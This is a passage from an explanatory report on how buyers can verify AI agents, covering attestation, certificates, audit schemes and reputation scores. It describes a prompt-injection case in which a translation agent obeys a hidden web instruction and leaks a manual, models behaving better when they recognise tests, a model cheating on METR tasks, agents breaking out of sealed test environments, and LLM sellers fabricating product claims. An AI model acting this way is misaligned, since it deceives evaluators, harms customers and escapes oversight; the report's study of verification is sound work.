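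Attesting to training is harder because the data may not fit in protected memory. The software has to read records from an ordinary disk, often in random order, and the machine's owner could change a record after the software has measured it. PAL*M therefore hashes each record *d* when it reads it, together with the record's position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

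Here *q* is a very large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random sampling does not change *H*. If someone swaps two records on the disk, their position numbers no longer match and *H* changes.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, although a few of their measurements are slightly higher. Attestation took at most 0.5% of the running time in the translation test and 2.3% in fine-tuning (further training on specialised data). In a 50-question chat session, it took 3.8% to 11.4%, depending on the model.

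Attestation causes a much larger relative slowdown when it covers a single question. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because hashing took 27 seconds, nearly all of it for the model's weights. Hashing took only about one second longer for the 50-question session, so a provider can spread that time over many questions. These figures exclude the overhead of protected mode, which was also on in the comparison runs.

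### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge machine learning relies on cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed model turned a given input into a given output. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

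| | Tests of outputs | Remote attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer has to rely on | A genuine model to compare with, and a provider that does not recognise the test | The chip makers, the reference values and the physical security of the machine | The mathematics behind the proof, and a trustworthy link between the commitment and the named model |
| Cost | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests, plus a few minutes of GPU time | About 1–3% of output in a well-configured system, plus the cost of hashing | Prohibitive for large language models |
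| Evidence that the provider deletes the file | None | Yes, if the attested code controls every copy | None |

The entry on cost in the last column comes from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), which describes these proofs as a medium- to long-term option for models with tens of billions of parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which verifying a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network small by current standards, took about 15 minutes. That figure is for training and is two years old, so it gives only a rough idea of how long a proof for a translated chapter would take today.

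Attestation suits the manufacturer's job better than a proof would, even if the proof took little compute to produce. The company would have to read the manual to run the model on it, and a proof that the right model produced the translation would not stop the company from keeping a copy. Proofs are better suited to jobs where the input is public and only the result matters.

### Forged reports and endorsed machines

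Attestation assumes that nobody can extract the attestation key from the hardware. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that on some current processors these secrets include the attestation key. An attacker who has the key can sign any measurement and any random number, so a forged report passes all of the file server's checks. PAL*M's threat model excludes physical attacks, so its guarantees do not hold against such an attacker.

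This is a serious problem for agents because the party with physical access may be the one whose honesty is in doubt. If the translation company keeps the server in its own office, it has plenty of time to attack it. Sakurai does not expect a robust fix soon because it would require changing how processors encrypt memory.

TEE Anchor adds a check on who looks after the machine. A cloud provider, for example, reads the unique identifier of each processor in its guarded data centres and signs a certificate containing it. The file server performs the usual attestation, then compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the cloud provider's certificate. A fraudster with a machine at home can download the certificate, but the identifiers will not match. A key stolen from that machine does not help either, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor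 it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. If the cloud provider discovers tampering with a machine, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each company's scheme works only on its own processors, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. Other proposals use a separate security chip or a software version of one, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its part of the evidence. TEE Anchor works on processors from several makers, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version on an emulator.

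The endorsement is only as reliable as the organisation's physical security and staff. TEE Anchor does not protect against somebody who can reach an endorsed machine, or who tampered with it before delivery. The translation company also gains nothing by endorsing its own office server. To convince the manufacturer, it would have to rent a machine from an organisation that the manufacturer already trusts and that has no reason to help the translation company cheat.

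### An attested agent that obeys a hostile web page

Suppose the hardware is sound and every measurement matches. While working on the first chapter, the translation agent looks up a technical term in an online glossary. Somebody has hidden an instruction on the page for AI agents to send the document they are working on to an outside address "for a terminology check". The agent obeys and leaks the unpublished specifications.

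If the file server requests a new report a minute later, it will get the same measurement, because nobody has changed the weights or the code. The measurement covers the software that the processor loaded at the start, while the web page arrived later as data. The unmodified model responded to that page, and the report correctly identifies the model. As Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

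A provider can also supply evidence of what the agent read. Bicakci proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications, since applicants might hide instructions in their documents. Software first removes invisible text and flags phrases that look like commands to the model. The system then signs a record with hashes of the original document, the cleaned version, the model and its scoring rules, along with the model's output. In the translation case, a similar record would help an investigator establish which page the agent had read, but it would not have stopped the leak. Bicakci considers prompt injection unsolved. Filtering is especially difficult for an agent that translates product manuals, because manuals consist largely of instructions.

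Attestation gives stronger assurance about decisions that ordinary code makes. Suppose the attested software includes a network filter that blocks all traffic except to the glossary and the manufacturer's file server. The model may still obey the hidden sentence, but the filter will stop it from sending the file to the outside address. The manufacturer can rely on this without knowing how the model responds to hostile text. An attacker who runs the glossary could still receive parts of the manual if the agent put them into its search terms.

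### What the measurement has to include

A valid report can cover very little. If the company measures only the program that starts the agent, it can change almost everything that affects the translation without changing the hash. To be useful to the manufacturer, the report has to cover at least four things.

- **The weights.** These include any small add-on files from later fine-tuning. A quantized copy has different weights, so a hash exposes the substitution that Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not detect.
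- **The system prompt.** This is the operator's standing instructions to the model. With the same weights, an agent told to shorten difficult passages will produce a different manual. Publishing the prompt lets buyers inspect it, but it also lets attackers rehearse against it. Bicakci's design avoids this by letting an auditor check the hash of instructions that applicants never see.
- **The tools.** The evidence has to cover the programs the agent can run, the addresses it can contact and the limits on each. If a tool runs on another machine, the report covers only the agent's side of the exchange. The same is true if the agent rents its language model from another firm. That firm then needs to supply its own attestation, or the manufacturer is back to testing outputs.
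- **The update policy.** The manufacturer needs to know who can change the software and which changes it will accept. If its file server accepts only one hash, every harmless bug fix will interrupt the job until somebody approves the new version. If it accepts any version that the translation company signs, the company can replace the agent with a worse one overnight. An independent auditor could instead approve each version and enter its hash in a public transparency log. The file server would then request a fresh report before each job and refuse any version that is not in the log.

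## Tests and audits as certificates of behaviour

The translation company can hire an independent laboratory to test its agent. If the agent passes, the laboratory issues a certificate of behaviour, a signed statement of which tests or audit the agent passed and when. Attestation shows the manufacturer which software is running, and a certificate adds evidence of how that software behaves, such as whether it translates torque settings correctly and whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document.

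### What a certificate has to contain

An "independently tested" badge is of little use to the buyer's agent. The table lists what a useful certificate contains, with a hypothetical example.

| Item | Example | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and list of tools | The company may have changed the agent since the test |
| Tests | 400 passages from German technical manuals; 200 documents with hidden instructions | A general translation test may contain no torque settings |
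| Results | 388 passages correct; no leaks in 200 documents | A bare "pass" conceals how demanding the test was |
| Date | 10 March 2026 | Attackers may have found new methods since |
| Expiry | 9 March 2027, or the first relevant change to the agent | Without it, an old result looks current |
| Tester | The laboratory's name, key and other business with the company | Anyone can set up a laboratory and sign certificates |
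| Payer | The translation company, for a flat fee of $2,000 | The tester may want to please whoever pays |

An agent that passes every trial may still leak the file. If it leaks in a share *p* of cases, the probability of no leaks in 200 independent trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. For *p* = 1.5% this is about 5%, so after a clean result the laboratory can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1.5%. An agent that leaks the file in one case in a hundred would still have a 13% chance of a clean result. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

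The certificate should also give the number of attempts. Suppose the agent that leaks one document in a hundred can take the test ten times, with new documents each time, and its principal shows buyers only the best result. The chance of at least one clean result rises from 13% with one attempt to 76% with ten.

A change to the agent can make some test results out of date without affecting others. In March, the laboratory recorded no leaks because the translation agent had no internet access and could not send files anywhere, though it may have obeyed some of the hidden instructions. In June, the company gives it a tool for looking up terms in an online glossary. The translation score probably still holds because the weights are the same, but the result on leaks does not, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction can now send text to the glossary's website. The certificate's signature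 is still valid and its expiry date is months away, so the buyer's agent will notice the problem only if it compares the certified list of tools with the current one. If the company had replaced the language model instead, both results would be out of date.

If any change voided the whole certificate, frequently updated agents would be without one most of the time. A more practical certificate would list the components each result depends on, so that the company could have the laboratory rerun the affected tests after each update. This is affordable for automated tests but hardly for an audit in which people interview staff and read records.

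### Whether the test describes the deployed agent

A dishonest company could submit a better agent for testing than the one it sells. Attestation can expose such a swap, but it doesn't help when the same software behaves differently because it recognises a test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for remarks about being evaluated in the reasoning that models write before they answer. The share of cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Models also took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being tested. A good test score may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

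How much it overstates depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose an agent leaks a file in a share *p* of ordinary cases and never leaks when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of trials. The laboratory will then measure:

measured leak rate = (1 − *a*) × *p*

If an agent would misbehave in 5% of trials (*p*) but behaves well in the 20.6% it recognises as tests (*a*), the laboratory measures a rate of about 4%, which is a small error. If *a* is 90%, the laboratory measures 0.5%. The error is larger if the agent is best at recognising the trials in which it would otherwise misbehave. A model's written remarks are an imperfect measure of *a*, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

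Agents can also spoil a test by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR said its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust because the model had cheated. Evaluators have no good way to score such attempts, because counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have completed honestly.

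Some agents have gained access to outside systems during tests. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into the systems of outside organisations. A laboratory therefore has to secure its test environment before it tests an agent for hacking.

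One response is to rely less on staged tests. Under a November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will examine. Only one concerns behaviour in evaluations. The others are that training did not reward subversion, that models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records of internal use are valuable because the model was doing real work, with fewer signs that it was being tested. A small laboratory testing the translation agent would need similar access to the company's logs, which contain other customers' documents.

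### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong applicants

A certificate can mislead even if nobody forges it and no agent recognises a test. Around 2006, the best-known privacy seal on the web came from TRUSTe, which charged websites for certification. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman compared certified sites with other popular websites, measuring trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a separate service. He explains in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that SiteAdvisor's robots checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see which sites sent spam.

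About 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with about 2.5% of the others. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal. Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, since shops and similar sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to do something that SiteAdvisor objects to. The difference remained large and statistically significant.

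TRUSTe disputed the study, objecting that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, that it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, and that some of the certified sites Edelman had criticised by name were no longer in TRUSTe's programme. The first objection is partly fair, since a site might handle personal data properly and still distribute unwanted software. The second does not explain the result, because an overly strict SiteAdvisor would have rated more sites untrustworthy whether or not they had the seal, unless it was stricter with certified sites in particular.

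The pattern is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people the other side least wants. In Spence's model, a signal works because it costs untrustworthy applicants more. A lax seal costs everyone the same, and it can be worth more to the untrustworthy. Suppose a seal for translation agents costs $20 and involves no real test. An agent with a well-known principal and years of satisfied customers might gain $10 in extra business from the seal, because buyers already trust the agent. An agent with a doubtful past might gain $50, so only the second agent has a reason to buy the seal.

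The issuer has little incentive to stop this. Edelman points out that an issuer is unlikely to set tough rules when it is paid for each certificate and gets nothing for turning an applicant away. But he found no such problem with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, which seemed to have some positive value as a signal. So the buyer's agent should give more weight to a certificate if its issuer rejects more applicants, and a certifier could make itself more credible by publishing how many it rejects.

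### Changing who pays the auditor

Strict rules also need auditors who are willing to report failures. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

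In a two-year experiment, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided the plants into two groups. They kept the existing system for the control group and made three main changes for the treatment group.

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold the fee.
- They sent a second team to repeat the measurements at randomly chosen plants, a procedure known as a back-check. An auditor who invented a reading could expect to be caught some of the time.

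Duflo and colleagues also used the back-checks to measure how often auditors in each group reported falsely. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was over the limit. The treatment plants then reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused much of the false reporting, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the comparison does not show how much each one contributed. A reformer who copied only the central payment might not get the same result.

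A marketplace for translation agents could copy the whole arrangement by charging every seller a testing fee, assigning one of several laboratories at random and having a second laboratory repeat one test in ten. The back-checks would be easier than in Gujarat, where emissions could change between visits, because the second laboratory could run an identical copy of the agent on the same kinds of documents. Back-checks are harder for audits of a company's procedures, since two competent auditors can disagree about whether it has followed its own safety plan.

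### Who chooses, pays and publishes in AI audits

The main AI audit schemes now in law or under way apply mostly to the developers of the largest models. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, so the manufacturer would learn little from them about whether a particular translation agent leaks files. But they show how far current practice is from the arrangement in Gujarat.

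| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, which may not tie the fee to the results | A summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | The law leaves this open | The law leaves this open but allows reasonable payment for the audit | Information about the auditor; the report goes to the audited company |
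| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for itself | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may use their own money | Depends on the agreement; companies can demand redactions |
| White House accord | Each company | The accord does not specify | The accord does not require publication |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it then as the only US AI law that required third-party audits. The audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for managing catastrophic risks.

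The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must cover deviations from the rules, the audit's methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may make redactions for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but must describe and explain them as far as those reasons allow.

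The Act forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. But the developer chooses the auditor. It can pay the full fee after a critical report and hire somebody else next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not provide for random assignment of auditors, central payment or back-checks. Its audits also concern the developer's procedures, so even a flawless report does not certify how any one model behaves.

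California's AB 1405 regulates auditors of AI companies. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 2029, after which only registered auditors may offer audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Ramos, who covered the signing, reports that the governor also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for such audits. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe its scope, results and any gaps in the evidence, but the auditor has to give it only to the audited company.

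Auditors may not review their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill, in CalMatters' record, would also have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law omits this ban, so an auditor can join the company soon after approving its controls.

To register, an auditor provides information about its business and methods and pays a fee. It must then display its registration number in its advertising. Customers may treat the number as a seal of quality, although the law requires the registry to state that registration is not an endorsement. Unlike the buyer of a lax seal, a registered auditor can lose its registration for breaking the rules, and the public can report misconduct. How well this works will depend on how many reports the state investigates, since the law permits investigations but does not require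 them.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit them. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

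The terms Anthropic announced in October vary by evaluator. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

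Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly for the work. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. An unfavourable finding could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove the direct payment but leave Anthropic in control of which evaluators get access.

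OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

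The White House accord is the least specific of the schemes. It is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended and reports to a committee of its board. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could therefore meet this commitment with a narrow audit by a friendly firm and keep the report private.

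Random assignment would be difficult for these companies at present. Few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier model, and developers have good reason to be careful about whom they let into their systems. A government could address part of this by vetting auditors. DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but the government could revoke the licence of any that reported falsely.

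## How reputation scores are built from feedback

A certificate describes how an agent behaved during a test, while reputation comes from paid work for real customers and so can cover situations that testers didn't anticipate. Reputation also gives the principal a reason to keep its agent honest, because a bad report can reduce the principal's orders for months.

### When a good reputation is worth keeping

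Suppose a translation agent earns its principal a profit of *v* each week as long as customers trust it. The principal values next week's money at a fraction *d* of this week's, partly because it may have left the market by then. If the agent cheats, the principal makes an extra gain once, customers find out, and nobody hires the agent again. The principal loses *v* in every later week, and the value of that loss today is:

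*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*)

Honesty pays if the one-off gain from cheating is at most this amount. With *v* = $5 and *d* = 0.9, the limit is $45. The principal would not have its agent skip a chapter to save $20 in computing costs, but concern for the agent's reputation would not stop it from selling the manufacturer's unpublished specifications to a competitor for $10,000. A principal that is about to leave the market has a lower *d*, and at *d* = 0.5 the limit is only $5.

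The calculation assumes that the agent's identity lasts. If the principal can return under a new name, it loses only the old name's advantage over a new one. The calculation also assumes that reports are accurate. If customers notice one case of cheating in five, the expected loss from cheating once falls from $45 to $9, and they may never notice a leak. Finally, it assumes that customers read the reports and take their business elsewhere.

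*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a more general result for games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Even when partners change every round, rational players can sustain cooperation if they can see each other's histories and are likely enough to play again. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and a market where everyone cheats and expects to be cheated can be just as stable.

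### Three ways to calculate a score

The simplest score is the mean, the share of reports that are good. One of the five candidates for the manual has 8 good reports out of 8, and another has 95 out of 100. The first has the higher mean, 1.00 to 0.95, although eight jobs are not much evidence.

The beta estimate corrects for this. For *r* good and *s* bad reports, it is:

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

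This is the same as taking the mean after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. An agent with no reports gets 0.50. The agent with 8 out of 8 gets 9/10 = 0.90, and the agent with 95 out of 100 gets 96/102 = 0.94, so the second agent now ranks higher. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics and is the best estimate of an agent's success rate if, before any reports arrive, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

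The same assumption gives a range of plausible success rates for each agent. There is a 5% chance that the first agent's true rate is below 72%, and the same chance that the second agent's is below about 90%. A cautious buyer could compare these lower figures instead of the scores.

A long record also makes the beta estimate slow to react. If the agent with 95 good reports fails its next ten jobs in a row, its score falls only to 96/112 = 0.86. A marketplace can give recent reports more weight, but then bad conduct also drops out of the record sooner.

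The mean and the beta estimate count every report equally. EigenTrust, an algorithm from file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from raters that are well rated themselves. It suits markets where agents hire each other. Suppose agents A, B and C exchange translation work. Each agent divides one unit of trust between the other two, in proportion to the good jobs minus bad jobs it has received from each, with negative results counted as zero.

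- A has a balance of six good jobs from B and two from C, so it gives 0.75 to B and 0.25 to C.
- B has a balance of four from each, so it gives 0.5 to A and 0.5 to C.
- C has had good work only from A, so it gives A the whole unit.

All three start with a score of one third. In each round, an agent's new score is the trust it receives, with each part multiplied by the giver's current score:

new A = 0.5 × B + 1 × C

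new B = 0.75 × A

new C = 0.25 × A + 0.5 × B

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Final | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

In the first round, all raters count equally, and B and C tie. B finishes ahead because all its support comes from A, the agent with the highest score, while two thirds of C's support comes from B.

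EigenTrust scores always add up to 1, even for three incompetent translators, so they rank agents without showing whether any of them is good. The manufacturer only buys translations, so nobody rates its work, and in this version of the algorithm its reports would count for nothing. The operator can give a fixed share of trust to a few raters it chooses, which also limits the influence of groups that praise each other.

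### What buyers pay for a good record

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes the best-known field experiment on reputation, which was run on eBay with an established vintage postcard dealer who co-wrote the paper. A seller's score was the number of users who had given positive feedback minus the number who had given negative feedback. The dealer's score was above 2,000, with only one negative.

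A seller prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. He used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new names. Because he described, packed and shipped everything himself, the comparison isolates the effect of the seller's feedback record. Studies of ordinary sales cannot easily do this, because an experienced seller may also write better descriptions and stock better goods.

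The dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller. That estimate is imprecise, as its confidence interval runs from just below zero to more than twice the estimate. It also comes from a single dealer, whose lots had an average starting price of about $13.

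If the premium were the same for translation agents, a good record would be worth about $31 on a $380 job. If an agent did one such job a week and *d* = 0.9, its future premiums would be worth about $277 today. A principal that could return under a new name at no cost would lose at most that amount by cheating.

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new sellers one or two negative comments saying that an item was not as described. Buyers were willing to pay these sellers as much as new sellers with a clean record, but the test used only 35 pairs of lots, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Buyers had reason to care about such comments, because in eBay data from 1999, 2.5% of sales by sellers with a short record and one earlier complaint led to another neutral or negative report, compared with 0.7% for sellers with a short, clean record.

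### Ratings that drift upwards

Sellers on eBay received negative feedback in only about 1% of sales. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found that the share of workers receiving a perfect five stars in a large online labour market rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces it examined.

Better work could explain such a rise in ratings, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but much less so than the stars. The researchers attribute more than half of the increase in stars to laxer standards. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

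The platform also asked employers for private ratings, which it did not show to the worker or to future employers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers usually could not tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

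Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers inflated ratings because they did not want to harm workers' prospects. Fear of retaliation does not explain the inflation well, since workers could not identify the rater. As high ratings become normal, the same low rating does more harm, so employers become even more reluctant to give it. Inflation is hard to prevent because ratings that did not affect anyone's prospects would also be useless to buyers.

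Inflated ratings can still be informative if good and bad sellers receive them at different rates. Suppose a good translation agent gets five stars for 98% of its jobs and a bad one for 80%. After 25 jobs, the good agent has a 60% chance of a perfect record and the bad one has a 0.4% chance. If inflation raises the five-star rates to 99.5% and 97%, those chances become 88% and 47%, so a perfect record is much weaker evidence that an agent is good. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time despite biased ratings. That result assumes buyers interpret the ratings well, but the buyers in the postcard experiment appeared to ignore negative comments.

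### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

A marketplace for agents also has to decide how to handle complaints it cannot check. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shopping platform where language models wrote the product listings. The models saw some of a product's true attributes and could add others. A claim such as "waterproof" counted as fabricated if the full product record did not support it.

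Even with an instruction to be honest, the fabrication rate under competitive pressure was 63% to 80%, depending on the model. The wording of the pressure probably explains part of this. One version of the prompt gave beating competitors as the seller's "ONLY objective", and another included the line "Ignore generic disclaimers", which the seller could take as permission to disregard the honesty instruction. The four models were also fairly old by 2026. The result shows that an honesty instruction is easy to override, but it doesn't show how often a seller's agent would lie under a milder prompt.

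The platform in the simulation never learns which claims are true. It sees only the complaint rate, *D*, which includes mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers. Each seller has a reputation, *r*, between 0 and 1, which the platform shows as up to five stars. A low reputation reduces sales. Every round, the reputation recovers a little and then falls by the penalty:

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) max(0, *D* − *τ*)

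Here *c* sets the overall severity, *τ* is the complaint rate the platform tolerates, and *λ* determines how much faster the penalty grows for sellers with a good reputation. Yang and colleagues use *λ* = 3.6 and *τ* = 0.075.

The forgiven rate protects honest sellers from penalties for mistaken complaints. In the basic simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so an honest seller has a complaint rate of about 0.05. This is below the forgiven rate of 0.075, so the seller receives no penalty. A penalty proportional to all complaints would lower an honest seller's reputation round after round. The platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, if enough sellers are nearly honest.

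Now take a seller with a complaint rate of 0.175, which is 0.10 above the forgiven rate, and let *c* = 1.

- With a reputation of 0.9 (4.5 stars), the penalty is (1 + 3.6 × 0.9) × 0.10 = 0.424, which takes the seller down to about 2.4 stars.
- With a reputation of 0.2 (one star), the penalty is (1 + 3.6 × 0.2) × 0.10 = 0.172.

The better-rated seller is penalized about two and a half times as heavily for the same complaint rate, because buyers in the model check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain less often about the same lies. A misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with a reputation of 0 as about one with a reputation of 1, and the factor 1 + *λr* compensates for this difference.

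Yang and colleagues assumed this decline in detection and did not measure it. If customers of a five-star translation agent complain as readily as anyone else's, the formula punishes the best-rated agents up to 4.6 times as hard for the same conduct. The researchers suggest estimating the effect from audits. A marketplace could check a random sample of jobs from highly and poorly rated agents and compare what share of the bad jobs in each group had led to a complaint.

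In the simulation, honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under this penalty and 89% to 96% under the other active penalties, including one based on the beta estimate. This penalty also scored best with all four models on a measure that combines misled buyers with honest sellers' lost sales.

A small agent could fare worse than these averages suggest. With 20 jobs in a round and a 5% chance of a mistaken complaint on each, an honest agent has a 26% chance of getting at least two complaints, enough to put it over the forgiven rate. With 500 jobs, its chance of exceeding the rate is less than 1%. A marketplace with many small sellers would have to count complaints over a longer period or forgive more of them.

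A seller can also lie without losing its reputation if complaints stay within the forgiven rate. Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational seller that kept complaints exactly at this limit would mislead about 2% of buyers, or about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. The language models they told to try this strategy could not judge the limit and lied so often that they lost their reputation. A principal could carry out the strategy better with a short program that counts complaints.

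The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of sellers that lied, and hardly changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when the software also responded to a drop in reputation by adding a note to the seller's instructions, telling it that a recent change to its listing was hurting sales and should be reversed. When the note stayed in place, fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

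Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and a neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect. But the effective note also includes an instruction, so obedience could explain part of the result. In a real marketplace, the seller's principal writes its instructions and could leave out such a note if it profits from the lies, though an honest principal might welcome one.

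### Which entity a score belongs to

A penalty deters cheating only if it falls on someone who minds losing money, so it must fall on the principal, because a language model loses nothing when it is replaced. But a score should also predict how the next job will go, which depends largely on the software. After the translation company switches to a cheaper model, its 95 good reports still give the principal something to lose, but they describe the old model's work.

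| Score belongs to | After a change of model | After a sale of the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The new model's score applies | The score stays the same | It mixes careful and careless operators |
| The deployment, meaning one combination of model, prompt and tools | The score starts again | The score stays the same until the new owner changes something | Each version has few reports |
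| The principal | The score stays the same | The new owner's score applies | It hides differences between the principal's agents |

A score for the model can draw on thousands of jobs at many companies, which helps show, for example, whether the model tends to get torque settings wrong. But it would be unfair to a company whose careful prompt and extra checks prevent those errors. A score for the deployment most accurately describes what the buyer would get, but an agent that changes every two weeks may never collect enough reports. A score for the principal suits questions of honesty, such as whether the company sells its customers' documents.

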